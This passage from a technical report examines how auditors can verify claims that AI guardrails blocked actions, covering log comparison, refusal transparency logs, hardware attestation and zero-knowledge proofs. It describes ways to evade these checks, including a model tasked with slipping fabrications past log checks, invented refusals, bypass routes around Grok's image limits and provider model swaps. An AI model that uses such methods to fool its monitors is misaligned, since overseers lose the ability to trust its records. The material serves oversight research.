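The models also overestimated the strength of their evidence. They labelled 87% to 96% of the passages they cited as resting on more than the agent's own words, but a mechanical check found that only 41% to 69% did. A firm that has a language model review its logs should therefore not rely on the model's own assessment of how well its conclusions are supported.

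### Comparing in both directions

A harness has to call a model and act through programs and files, so the researchers placed a recorder at each point. A proxy between the harness and the model stored every request and reply, while a monitor on the machine recorded which processes started and which files changed. Kernel-level monitoring, described earlier, can serve as the machine monitor. In the strictest tests, the harness could reach the network only through the proxy and had no permission to write the monitor's entries.

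A program then compares this independent record with the harness's log. Anything found only in the independent record is an omission from the log, and anything found only in the log is a fabrication or a rewrite. On aider's 28 falsified runs, this comparison found every missing reply and every invented claim.

The program needs a list of exceptions because a harness legitimately writes some text that never crosses either boundary, but this list can mislead the program's user. On 115 altered logs from new runs, the checks found 109 alterations: 43 of 44 omissions, 28 of 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 fabrications. But with only the exceptions named in advance, they also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals. The researchers cut that number to one by adding exceptions after seeing the logs, so the lower figure is unreliable.

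They therefore fixed every rule before making 84 further runs with a different vendor's model. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for fabrications flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of the unaltered logs, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. All 199 unaltered logs in these two tests raised alarms when compared with the record of a different task, so the rules weren't simply too lax to flag anything.

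One of the two misses matters for claims about blocks. The log showed a failed test as passed, but the proxy had no copy of the test's output because it was the last tool output of the run and the harness never sent it back to the model. If an agent stops working after a denial, the proxy may have no copy of the denial message for the same reason.

The researchers also gave a model the rules and the independent record and asked it to slip one fabrication into each of 100 logs. The checks caught all 65 attempts that used new wording but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because they tested only whether the text had ever crossed the boundary. A stricter rule, under which each genuine entry can normally account for only one log entry, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness. Without such a rule, copies of one real "blocked"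 entry could inflate a count of blocks.

Comparing the log with model traffic can't detect false information that the harness both gives to the model and writes in the log. In 14 runs, a modified harness was set to replace a failing test's output with a passing one before it reached the model or the log. It did so in 11 runs, and in each the proxy's record matched the false log. But the monitor had also recorded the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. Checking this code exposed all 11 replacements and raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

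All these results come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and none of the tests involved a guardrail. The 64 out of 66 result is good evidence that the comparison can find false entries, but it isn't an estimate of how many failed blocks the comparison would catch in a customer-service system.

### Ten entries against eleven

Suppose a customer-support agent's log for one afternoon has ten entries for refunds, seven marked "executed" and three marked "blocked". The firm's network team runs a gateway that logs every request from the agent's machine to Stripe, after the approval service has made its decision. The gateway's log for that afternoon has eleven entries, four more than the number of refunds marked "executed".

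The totals suggest that one request is missing from the operator's log. But a blocked refund should never reach the gateway, so the auditor should expect seven entries there, not ten. Matching the entries by charge, amount and time gives this:

| Operator's log | Gateway's log | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 4 executed | 4 matching requests | The operator recorded these correctly |
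| 1 executed | 2 requests with the same idempotency key | Probably an automatic retry |
| 1 executed, for €40 | 1 request on that charge, for €400 | One log has the wrong amount; if it is the operator's, a refund limit may have failed |
| 1 executed | None | The harness never sent it, the entry is false, or the gateway lost its record |
| 1 blocked | None | No sign that the refund went out by this route |
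| 1 blocked | 1 identical request | The request went out despite the denial, unless someone approved it separately |
| 1 blocked, for €400 | 2 requests on that charge, for €200 each | The denied call didn't go out, but requests for the same total did |
| None | 1 request on another charge | The operator's log is incomplete, or somebody else used the account |

The operator claimed three blocks. One failed, unless there was a separate approval. Another stopped the original call, but the refund may still have gone through. A program that matched only request identifiers would have confirmed this block and listed the two €200 requests as unrelated.

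The remaining block looks sound, but the auditor should first explain the executed refund that the gateway didn't record. If the gateway lost that entry, it may also have lost a request that got past the block. The gateway may instead have had nothing to record, because a harness may never dispatch a command that the model requested, as *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) points out. But independent records lose entries too. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a log silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. A gateway that lost a tenth of its entries would miss about one failed block in ten. Stripe's list of refunds would show whether the executed refund went through. If the gateway numbers its entries, as *HANSARD* proposes, a gap in the numbers would suggest that it lost one.

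The gateway's log also can't show that the blocked refund was ever proposed, because a real block and an invented one both leave no entry in it. An operator who wanted to make a guardrail look useful could add a hundred false "blocked" entries to its own log without contradicting the gateway's. To rule this out, the auditor needs a record of the model's outputs, where each proposed tool call should appear whether or not a control later stopped it.

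The auditor should also fix the list of acceptable differences, such as automatic retries, in advance, because it is part of the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor shouldn't add an explanation such as "probably a test by the network team" to the list after finding a request that doesn't match.

### Who should keep the independent record

The network team's gateway is a good check on a faulty harness but a poor one on a dishonest firm, because both teams have the same employer. *Hearsay* has the same weakness, since whoever owned its database could switch off the protection against deletion. The researchers therefore fetched the model provider's own stored copies, which the operator couldn't change. All 708 copies from the 84 runs matched the proxy's record byte for byte.

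A provider's copy shows what the model received and proposed, but not whether a tool ran. Some copies may also be missing. For two other harnesses, which streamed their answers, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. Retention is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. For customers with zero data retention, it leaves prompts and answers out of those logs and overrides any request to store a response. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic doesn't keep conversation content by default but requires 30 days' retention for certain models, including Claude Fable 5.2. If its safety systems flag content, it may keep that content for up to two years. An auditor who starts work in June on a claim about March will usually find no copies left, so somebody has to collect them during the period being audited.

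If a firm uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's service, any retained data stays with the cloud host. The host's logs can last longer, but the firm may have to switch them on. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists Google's data-access logs for Vertex AI as off by default and kept for 30 to 400 days. A host is also less independent when the claim concerns its own product. If AWS supplies both the filter and the log, the log can still help catch a dishonest customer, but not a fault that AWS would prefer not to disclose.

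For a denied refund, the best independent record is the payment system's, because that system records the refunds actually made. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes extending this approach to any service an agent calls. The service would sign a receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log, so that neither the agent nor its operator could forge one. No service had adopted the scheme when Figuera described it. The scheme is also better at proving that something happened than that it didn't, because the log could return only ten of twenty matching receipts and all ten would still verify. To treat a missing receipt as evidence that nothing happened, the owner would have to download the whole log, query several independent logs, or get a signed statement that the results are complete.

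An outside party that holds the record could still collude with the operator. Figuera concedes that a single false receipt from a colluding service would look genuine, and suggests checking whether other services involved in the same action also recorded it. An auditor of the refund claim could compare records from the model provider, the gateway and Stripe. Hiding a paid refund would then require all three records to be wrong in ways that agree with each other.

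An independent record also creates a privacy risk. Customer data can leak from a second copy of every prompt, and copies of blocked prompts contain the material that the filter was supposed to keep from spreading. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes one response, in which customers can keep the data on their own infrastructure or let OpenAI store it under encryption keys that the customers control. This helps confidentiality, but OpenAI's customer is often the operator whose claim is under audit, and evidence isn't independent if that operator can delete it or refuse to decrypt it.

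As a compromise, the provider could keep a fingerprint of each call it handles and leave the content with the operator. The auditor could then detect a missing or altered call without the provider storing any conversations. The provider would have to compute the fingerprints from its own traffic, not accept them from the operator.

The independent record needs little storage by comparison. In the 84 runs, it needed at least 1.08 times the space of the harness's logs. The researchers' system used 2.78 times the space of those logs, because two harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the system kept each version. The proxy added about a millisecond per call. Figuera's receipts take up 467 bytes each, so a million would need less than half a gigabyte.

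Maintenance probably takes more work. Each log format in *Hearsay* needed its own matching rule of 15 to 26 lines, and a software update could break that rule. Closing the routes around the proxy can also disrupt the agent. When the researchers first did this with aider, aider could no longer download a list of model limits and fell back to a much lower cap on answer length. Seven runs ended after a single call, and the researchers had to set the cap by hand and repeat the test.

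## Publishing signed records of refusals

To compare an operator's log with an independent record, an auditor needs access to both. The public had access to neither in January 2026, when the social network X announced limits on the images its AI chatbot Grok would make. Two proposals would have operators publish signed evidence of what their systems refuse.

### What X announced and what testers found

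Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on X and on its own website. According to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), all users got its image generation and editing tools in December 2025. Many used the tools to undress people in photos. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

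On 9 January the company limited image tools to paying subscribers (Fortune, 2026). On 14 January X said it had "implemented technological measures" to stop Grok from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the nonprofit AI Forensics then found users could get around the limits through Grok's website or its separate image tool, Grok Imagine. X seems to have closed only one of several routes.

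Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, which gives the fullest figures, reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, although its public account on X was producing fewer such images than before.

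The compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, which is weak evidence that the controls had improved. If the two batches were equally hard, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in ten. X and xAI didn't answer Reuters' questions about what had changed. Only seven of the 24 unsuccessful prompts produced a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases Grok gave no reply, showed a generic error or drew a different person, so the reporters often couldn't tell whether a control had stopped the request.

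Regulators also had trouble getting evidence. Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, called X's announcement "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. X had answered Ofcom's first questions by 9 January, but when a member of the public asked for the answer, Ofcom said it couldn't disclose it. By 14 October, Ofcom had made no finding about illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026).

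Tech Policy Press' *X tried to sidestep Brazil's inquiry on AI deepfakes* reports that X said it had removed 5,300 posts and suspended 730 accounts. Those figures count actions X took after content was posted, so they aren't evidence that Grok refused anything. In February, Brazilian authorities found that X had supplied no evidence or technical documentation that its measures worked, and their own preliminary tests indicated that the measures didn't work.

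A Dutch court reached a similar conclusion on 26 March. xAI had argued that it couldn't stop all abuse, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). X and xAI pointed to filters that reject certain requests. But they failed to show that their measures were effective, and the other side's screenshots showed Grok still making sexual deepfakes, according to Golunova's *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (2026). The court banned these images, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €10 million.

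Screenshots contradicted the claim that the controls worked, but they couldn't show how many requests Grok had refused, which controls had blocked them, or when those controls started working.

### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is a list of signed statements that anyone with access can check and that its keeper can only add to. Many such logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the fingerprints of all the entries into one. For a log with eight entries:

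1. The log's keeper computes a fingerprint of each entry.
2. The keeper joins the eight fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four.
3. The keeper does the same with the four, which leaves two, and then with those two, which leaves one, called the root.

Changing any entry changes the root. To check that entry 8 is in the log, an auditor needs only the fingerprints for entry 7, for entries 5 and 6 together, and for entries 1 to 4 together. The auditor hashes entry 8, combines the result with each of these three in turn, and compares the final fingerprint with the root. For a million entries, 20 fingerprints are enough. With a plain hash chain, the auditor would need far more of the log.

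A receipt is a proof of this kind, signed by the log's keeper. Anyone who has the keeper's public key can check it without contacting the keeper. If the keeper later removed the entry, the receipt would be evidence against them.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) sets out a general design for such logs, known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). The IETF published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard. An issuer, such as a software company, signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature and its own admission rules, adds the statement to the log, and returns a receipt. The service must never change, delete or reorder entries, and it must show everyone the same sequence. If a statement is too sensitive to share, the issuer can register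 its fingerprint instead.

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can register false statements or leave some statements unregistered. The paper advises people not to accept a signed statement unless they can find a receipt for it from a service they trust. That can work for software, because a customer can decline to install a program that lacks a receipt, but it's less likely to work for a chatbot, because users want the picture even if there's no receipt.

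### One outcome for every attempt

Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, applies this design to refusals and cites the Grok incident as a reason for doing so. In version 04, from October 2026, an AI service signs a record when a request arrives and another when it has an outcome:

| Record | Meaning | Required details | Optional details |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTEMPT | A request arrived | Fingerprint of the prompt, type of input | Fingerprints of uploaded images, pseudonym for the user, model, policy |
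| DENY | The service refused it | ID of the attempt | Risk category and score, reason, whether a person was involved |
| GENERATE | The service produced content | ID of the attempt | Fingerprint of the output |
| ERROR | The system failed | ID of the attempt | Error code and message |

Every record also has a unique ID, a timestamp and the issuer's name. The service must create the ATTEMPT record before any safety check begins, so that it can't leave out requests with unfavorable results.

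The policy and risk category are optional fields, but an auditor needs the policy to tell which rules applied to a request, and the risk category to distinguish a refusal to copy an artist's style from a refusal to undress someone. A regulator who wanted to use these records would have to make both fields compulsory.

Kamimura forbids storing the original prompt, because a log of refused requests would otherwise become a collection of harmful material. But a fingerprint doesn't fully hide a prompt, because anyone who can search the log can hash likely prompts, such as "put her in a bikini", and look for matches. Kamimura suggests access controls, limits on the number of searches and deletion after a set time. Each of these also makes the log harder for outsiders to check.

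The main rule is that every registered attempt must have exactly one outcome:

attempts = refusals + generations + errors

Suppose a log records 1,000 attempts, 940 generations, 52 refusals and 5 errors. The outcomes add up to 997, so three attempts are unexplained. They may still be in progress, or the service may have failed to log how they ended. Until the auditor knows which, the service can't count them as refusals. It can't count the five errors as refusals either, since an error isn't a policy decision.

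As with the request counts earlier, the auditor has to match individual records as well as compare totals. If one attempt has both a refusal and a generation, possibly because a block failed, and another has no outcome, the two errors cancel out and the totals still agree.

### What a balanced log can hide

Suppose the three unexplained attempts turn out to be slow requests that ended in images. The log now has 943 generations, 52 refusals and 5 errors, which add up to 1,000. Three kinds of misconduct would leave it just as well balanced:

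| What the operator did | Attempts | Generated | Refused | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged every request | 1,000 | 943 | 52 | 5 |
| Also made 200 images by a route that skips the log | 1,000 | 943 | 52 | 5 |
| Dropped 40 attempts and their images before registering the rest | 960 | 903 | 52 | 5 |
| Invented 500 attempts and a refusal for each | 1,500 | 943 | 552 | 5 |

Kamimura states that the method alone can't detect a system that bypasses logging entirely, as the second row illustrates. If X had logged requests made inside X but not those made on Grok's website, the log would have balanced even though people were still using the website.

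For the third row, Kamimura notes that removing an attempt and its outcome keeps the sums equal. The transparency service's log would expose the removal if the operator had already registered the records. But the draft's basic set-up calls for registration only about once a day, which gives the operator time to delete records before registering them. Its strictest set-up calls for registration within seconds.

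The invented refusals in the last row would raise the apparent refusal rate from 5.2% to 36.8%. Receipts wouldn't reveal this, since they prove only that the operator registered the records.

Even an honest log might not have exposed Grok's main fault, which was fulfilling requests it should have refused. Each fulfilled request would have produced one ATTEMPT and one GENERATE, so a complete log could have balanced. Kamimura makes the narrower point that a record establishes that the operator claimed a refusal, and when, but not that the refusal was correct. To find wrongly fulfilled requests, an auditor would need the prompts or images themselves, and could use the fingerprints to check that the operator had handed over the right ones.

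Outsiders could still catch some omissions if they had access to the log. Reuters' reporters knew all 98 of their prompts, so they could have hashed each one and searched for its ATTEMPT record, provided they knew exactly what text the service hashed. A missing record would have shown that the log was incomplete. Someone who found a suspicious image online could also search for its fingerprint, but logging the fingerprint is optional, and resizing or re-saving an image changes it.

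Earlier versions of the draft made stronger claims. In version 03, from August 2026, Kamimura wrote that creating the ATTEMPT first "prevents selective logging" and described one setup as suitable for regulatory compliance. Version 04 says only that an attempt without an outcome is visible if the operator registered the attempt, and that following the recommended practices doesn't by itself establish compliance with any regulation. If a supplier cites the draft, the buyer should ask which version.

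Unlike the SCITT architecture, this is an individual draft that the IETF hasn't adopted as a standard. Its author, Kamimura, belongs to the VeritasChain Standards Organization, which is promoting its own specification, CAP-SRP. The draft describes how CAP-SRP records refusals. Kamimura knows of no outside implementation. VeritasChain has published a proof of concept but hasn't assessed whether it conforms to the draft, and no regulator, court or auditor has accepted a set of these records as evidence.

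### Signing the results of attacks

*Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) proposes that operators attack their own systems and publish a signed report, called a refusal digest, instead of recording users' requests. It is also an individual draft, not an adopted standard, and is meant for systems that decide what AI agents may do, not for image generators.

Each attack runs against a fresh, isolated copy of the system. For example, one attack tries to pass an illegal amendment to the system's rules, which would add an `AmendmentRatified` entry to the event log if it succeeded. The digest contains the attack, the exact error message the system returned, the entries a successful attack would have created, and the full event log of the attempt. A verifier checks the signatures and fingerprints, confirms that none of those entries appear in the log, and counts the refusals again.

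If an attack gets through, the operator records it as an `unexpected_pass`, and the digest still passes verification. A "verified" label therefore doesn't show that the system refused every attack. To check that, readers must compare the number of refusals with the number of attacks.

The operator could also try to reuse the log of an old, successful run. To make this harder, each digest includes a seed, a 32-byte value that determines details such as the identifiers used in the run. A log recorded with one seed won't match a digest that has a different seed.

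But the seed doesn't prove when the run took place. The operator chooses the first seed, and Sabey recommends deriving each later one from the previous digest. An operator could produce a year of digests in an afternoon, put false dates on them and release one a week. Registering each digest with a transparency service would prove that it existed by a certain date, but it could have been produced much earlier. Since Sabey leaves the choice of seed open, an auditor could supply one just before the run to show that the digest wasn't produced in advance.

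Sabey also acknowledges that the operator vouches for its own run, that nothing ties the tested copy to the software customers use, and that a digest doesn't cover the time between runs. Sabey suggests that later versions could add a signature from an independent tester and a fingerprint of the deployed software.

The verifier also relies on the system's own event log, so if an attack took effect without creating an entry, the digest would show a refusal. Only an independent record of the attack's effects would reveal the error.

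Kamimura points out that the two drafts could complement each other. Refusal records cover real requests, but an auditor who has only fingerprints can't judge whether the service should have refused them. A digest covers only a chosen set of attacks, but the right response to each is known in advance. For Grok, such a set would have needed photo-editing requests sent through X, the website and Grok Imagine, because testing only X would have missed the routes that stayed open.

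The only deployment either draft describes is Sabey's own. According to Sabey, the format came from a production system that tracks which agent holds which authority, and the attacks run against it on a regular schedule. The draft gives no results from those runs.

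## Proving which guardrail code ran with hardware attestation

Sabey's refusal digests don't show that the operator tested the same software its customers use. Some processors can help show this by signing a statement about the program they have loaded.

A chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code running in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory even the operating system can't read. Checking that statement from another machine is called remote attestation. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a TEE separates the firm that runs the chip, such as a cloud company, from the firm that secures it, such as Intel, and from whoever controls the data.

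### How remote attestation works

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses remote attestation to prove that an agent's response passed through a published guardrail, while letting the developer keep the agent secret. The response is *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*), where *f* is the public program that contains the guardrail, *x* is the user's input and *s* is the private agent.

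1. The developer publishes the source code of *f*.
2. The TEE loads *f* and computes a measurement *m*, which is a hash of the loaded code.
3. The developer loads the agent *s*, which the TEE doesn't measure.
4. *f* runs the agent on *x*, applies the guardrail, and computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
5. The TEE signs *m* and *d* together, using a key that the developer can't extract.
6. The user checks the signature with the platform's public key, builds *f* from the published source to see whether it gives the same *m*, and hashes *x* and *r* to see whether they give *d*.

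The signature shows that a genuine TEE produced the statement, and *m* identifies the code. Because the code is public, the user can check that it computes *d* only after the guardrail has run. The user can also check whether *f* fails open when the guardrail times out, without relying on the operator's account of its settings. These checks require a reproducible build. If compiling the same source gives a different measurement each time, nobody outside can connect *m* to the published code.

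### What Proof-of-Guardrail showed

Jin and colleagues ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Nitro Enclaves, AWS's version of a TEE. Inside the enclave, a proxy that applied the guardrail was the only route from the agent to a language model. They then changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification detected the change every time. This is good evidence that they had connected the cryptography correctly, but none of the trials tried to get around the guardrail.

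The enclave made everything slower:

| Step | In the enclave | Outside it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content check (Llama Guard 3) | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Response to the same prompts | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Fact check (Loki) | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Response to the factual questions | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

Times varied so much between requests that these percentages are only rough. Producing an attestation took another 98 ms, and checking one took 5 ms. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the price of the small machine that could run the agent without an enclave. The total is still modest, at about $140 a month instead of $8, and a firm that already needs a larger machine would pay a smaller premium.

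The content guardrail caught only 54% of unsafe items, so nearly half of them would have passed with a valid attestation. Since the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can also test messages against a private copy until a harmful one gets through. The TEE doesn't measure the agent, so an agent that can run commands inside the enclave may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing *m*. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts, not executable code.

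The Telegram demonstration also left the user's input out of *d*, so the attestation covered only the agent's answer. A developer could take an attested "Yes, that's safe" and show it below a different question. In the example conversation, the agent's message includes the line "tee_verified: true", but any bot could print that, so a user has to request the full attestation and check it.

### When the guardrail's model runs elsewhere

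The content guardrail's model, Llama Guard 3, ran outside the enclave, and the program called it through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. The attestation therefore shows that the program requested a verdict and used the reply, but not which model produced that reply. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

Users would have trouble telling from the answers alone that a provider had substituted a cheaper model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their compressed versions. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. A provider can also recognise likely test prompts and send only those to the real model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a better test that detects providers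 that swap the model for only a small share of requests. But the test gives statistical evidence about a provider and can't prove which model produced a particular answer. It also analyses the wording of responses, and a guardrail usually returns little more than "safe" or "unsafe".

The alternative is to put the model inside the enclave too. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Attestable Audits* with a compressed 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the same size as the guardrail model. An auditor and a model owner who don't trust each other both send encrypted material to an enclave, which runs the auditor's test on the model and publishes a signed score. Later, each answer to a user comes with an attestation that binds together the model, prompt, answer and score.

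Nitro Enclaves have no access to graphics processors, so the model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on graphics processors that support TEEs. Compressing the model lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 58.9% to 51.4%, so a user should check which version the attested score belongs to.

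### From one response to every action

Even if every part of this works, the operator can still run a second copy of the agent on an ordinary server, with no guardrail, and answer some users from there. A user who checks every response can reject any that lacks an attestation. But if the agent requests a refund, the payment company acts on the request, and it doesn't normally check attestations. An auditor could hold a thousand valid attestations for refunds and have no sign of a refund that the second copy requested. By Zhao's lemma, the verdict on "every refund passed the guardrail" is undecidable.

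An operator can close this gap by controlling the credentials, which are the secret keys and logins that the payment company accepts. Let *K* be the set of all credentials that could have started a refund from the firm's Stripe account at any time in March. The guardrail approved every March refund if three conditions hold:

1. Stripe accepted no refund request without a credential in *K*.
2. Only enclaves with measurement *m* could use a credential in *K*.
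3. The code with measurement *m* sends a refund request only after the guardrail approves that exact request.

The argument is that any refund used a credential in *K*, so the measured code sent it, and so the guardrail had approved it. This fails if an employee has a spare key or a manager can issue refunds by logging in to Stripe's website, even though every existing attestation stays valid.

Unlike a silent log, this evidence doesn't depend on a complete record of actions, because a script or background process that bypasses the gateway has nothing to authenticate with. The auditor instead needs a complete list of the credentials and who could use them, which is much shorter than a log of everything an agent did.

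The condition works less well for models. The firm's Stripe balance can be reached only through one account, but an operator who wants unguarded text can open a second account with the model provider or use another model. The operator therefore has to limit claims about text to one account, or users have to insist on an attestation for every response.

Several recent designs meet part of the condition. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a gateway on a separate machine holds the secrets, the agent holds none, and the gateway logs its decision before any action is taken. But if an operator can modify the gateway without detection, it is only as trustworthy as the operator. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) places a similar control in front of tools but treats paths that bypass it as out of scope. It therefore assumes that the control holds the only credential, and the auditor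 still has to test that assumption.

### Checking who can use the credential

AWS sells the main component, a key management service called KMS. KMS can hold a key that decrypts the Stripe credential, with a policy that specifies the measurement of one enclave program. The enclave attaches its attestation when it requests decryption. KMS compares the attested measurements with the policy and denies the request if they differ or if the attestation is missing.

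Four things can still go wrong:

| What has to be true | What the auditor needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No other credential works | A list from Stripe of every key and login with refund rights, with all changes during March | Someone creates a key and deletes it an hour later |
| Nobody kept a copy | Proof that the enclave created the credential, or replaced it at start-up and cancelled the old one | An employee saved the key before encrypting it |
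| Only the measured code can decrypt it | Every policy that applies to the KMS key, with its history | An administrator grants access by a separate policy |
| The measured code is the published code | The source of every version used in March | An update in mid-month weakens the guardrail |

In AWS's instructions, the customer encrypts the secret before sending it to the enclave, so somebody has already had it in readable form. The KMS policy protects the encrypted copy but not any saved copy of the original. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) mentions that an enclave can generate encryption keys itself. The same idea would work here if the payment company let the enclave register a key that never left it.

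A more ordinary risk is that an administrator bypasses the attestation condition. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* warns that if a firm lets its general access policies govern the key, any administrator of those policies can write one that does this. An auditor who reads only the key's own policy would miss it. Prowler's *kms_key_enclave_attestation_not_enforced*, a check in a security-scanning tool, flags any permission on an enclave key that lacks the condition. However, it identifies enclave keys by their labels, the word "enclave" in their descriptions, or an existing attestation rule, so it would skip a key with none of these.

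An operator could also change the key's policy to allow a different program for an hour, then restore the old measurement. AWS records the measurement in CloudTrail, its log of account activity, whenever an enclave calls KMS. An auditor can search the log for any decryption in March with an unexpected measurement or none, as long as somebody outside the operator's team collected the log during the month. Legitimate updates to the guardrail change the measurement too, so a firm that updates weekly gives its auditor four or five versions to read for the month.

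### When the user's device does the checking

Apple reversed the arrangement for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for its phones and computers, by having the user's device enforce the rule. According to Apple, the device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a public list of software releases can decrypt it, even if another server receives it. The decryption key serves as the sole credential, and the check applies to every request, whether or not the user chooses to verify it.

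Google follows a similar rule with a weaker check. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Google's Private AI Compute gives a server its credentials only after comparing the server's attestation with "internal reference values". This may well enforce the rule, but outsiders can't confirm that it does because the values are Google's own.

Attestation also doesn't show that a program is well designed. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that checks attested AI services every day, found a design flaw at the provider RedPill in May 2026. For one group of models, the measured software included a remote login that gave the operator full control of the machine. The attestation correctly identified that software, but the operator could still log in. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out such access, even for staff dealing with an outage.

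On 5 May, a check that compares the model's name with the one requested found that the provider NEAR AI was silently serving a Qwen model to a customer who had requested DeepSeek-V3.1. The registry also found that a verification program from Phala read statements from Nvidia and Intel without checking their signatures, so a forged statement would have passed. Anyone who relies on "attestation verified" should find out exactly what the verification program checked.

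### Who still has to be trusted

Jin and colleagues trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the signing key. On Nitro, AWS both builds the protected environment and runs the data centre, so its attestations, like its logs, are weaker evidence for claims about AWS's own filter. Other services involve more parties. Cohere's *Security Model*, which covers the AI company's attested service, says customers need not trust Cohere or the cloud provider, but adds that some of the hardware maker's low-level software is closed source.

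Since 2025, researchers have published attacks that rely on physical access to the server. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both describe these attacks as out of scope. An operator that attests to its own guardrail on its own server is the party best placed to carry out such an attack. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that a verifier also needs evidence that the machine is in a cloud company's data centre, and reports that Google Cloud's attestations for Intel and AMD chips lacked a real endorsement of this kind.

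A cloud company can also be the attacker. Tom's Hardware describes a 2026 study in which a malicious host could forge attestation reports from AMD chips without physical access. Measurements can cover the chip's firmware, so a verifier can reject versions with known flaws, but attestations made before a flaw became public need to be rechecked. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which to trust. But one broken TEE would then be enough to leak the secret model or test.

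### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The operator publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that commits the operator to specific model weights, and expresses the model's calculation as a very large set of equations. The operator's software then proves that some set of values satisfies all the equations, without revealing the weights. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less, but producing it takes a lot of computation because the proof has to cover every intermediate value in the calculation.

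Costs differ widely between systems. *DiFR* (2025) cites one from 2025 that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, and calls such proofs impractical for production. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list much faster ones, including zkLLM from 2024 and two systems from 2026:

| System | Model size | Proving speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
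| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Just over 13 minutes to process 2,048 tokens once | One A100 graphics processor |
| DeepProve | 124 million and 270 million | 174 and 86 tokens per minute | Server processors |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | One H100 graphics processor |

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reached 1,855 tokens per minute by spreading the work over several machines. The figure for Attestable, a start-up, is far higher than the others. At Attestable's speed, proving a 500-token guardrail check would take about nine seconds, compared with a tenth of a second for an attestation. But according to noze, the company hadn't named its proof system as of 12 August, so outsiders couldn't assess how hard its proofs are to forge.

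A valid proof can also show less than it seems to. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps a model's structure and parameter count but chooses weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model, and the proof still verifies. A verifier can prevent this by computing the commitment from the guardrail model's published weights, but if the weights are secret, the verifier knows only that the operator used the same ones each time.

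Proofs don't remove the need for the sole credential either, because an operator can prove one guardrail check and then send the next request without any check. That need would go away only if the payment company verified the proof or attestation itself and refused every refund request that lacked one. No credential would then have to stay secret, because a leaked key would be useless without the guardrail's approval.

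## Testing with planted inputs and canary tokens

An attestation can show that every refund request passed through a published guardrail, but the guardrail may still miss half of what it should catch. To find out, someone has to plant events whose correct outcome they already know. There are three ways to do this, and they answer different questions:

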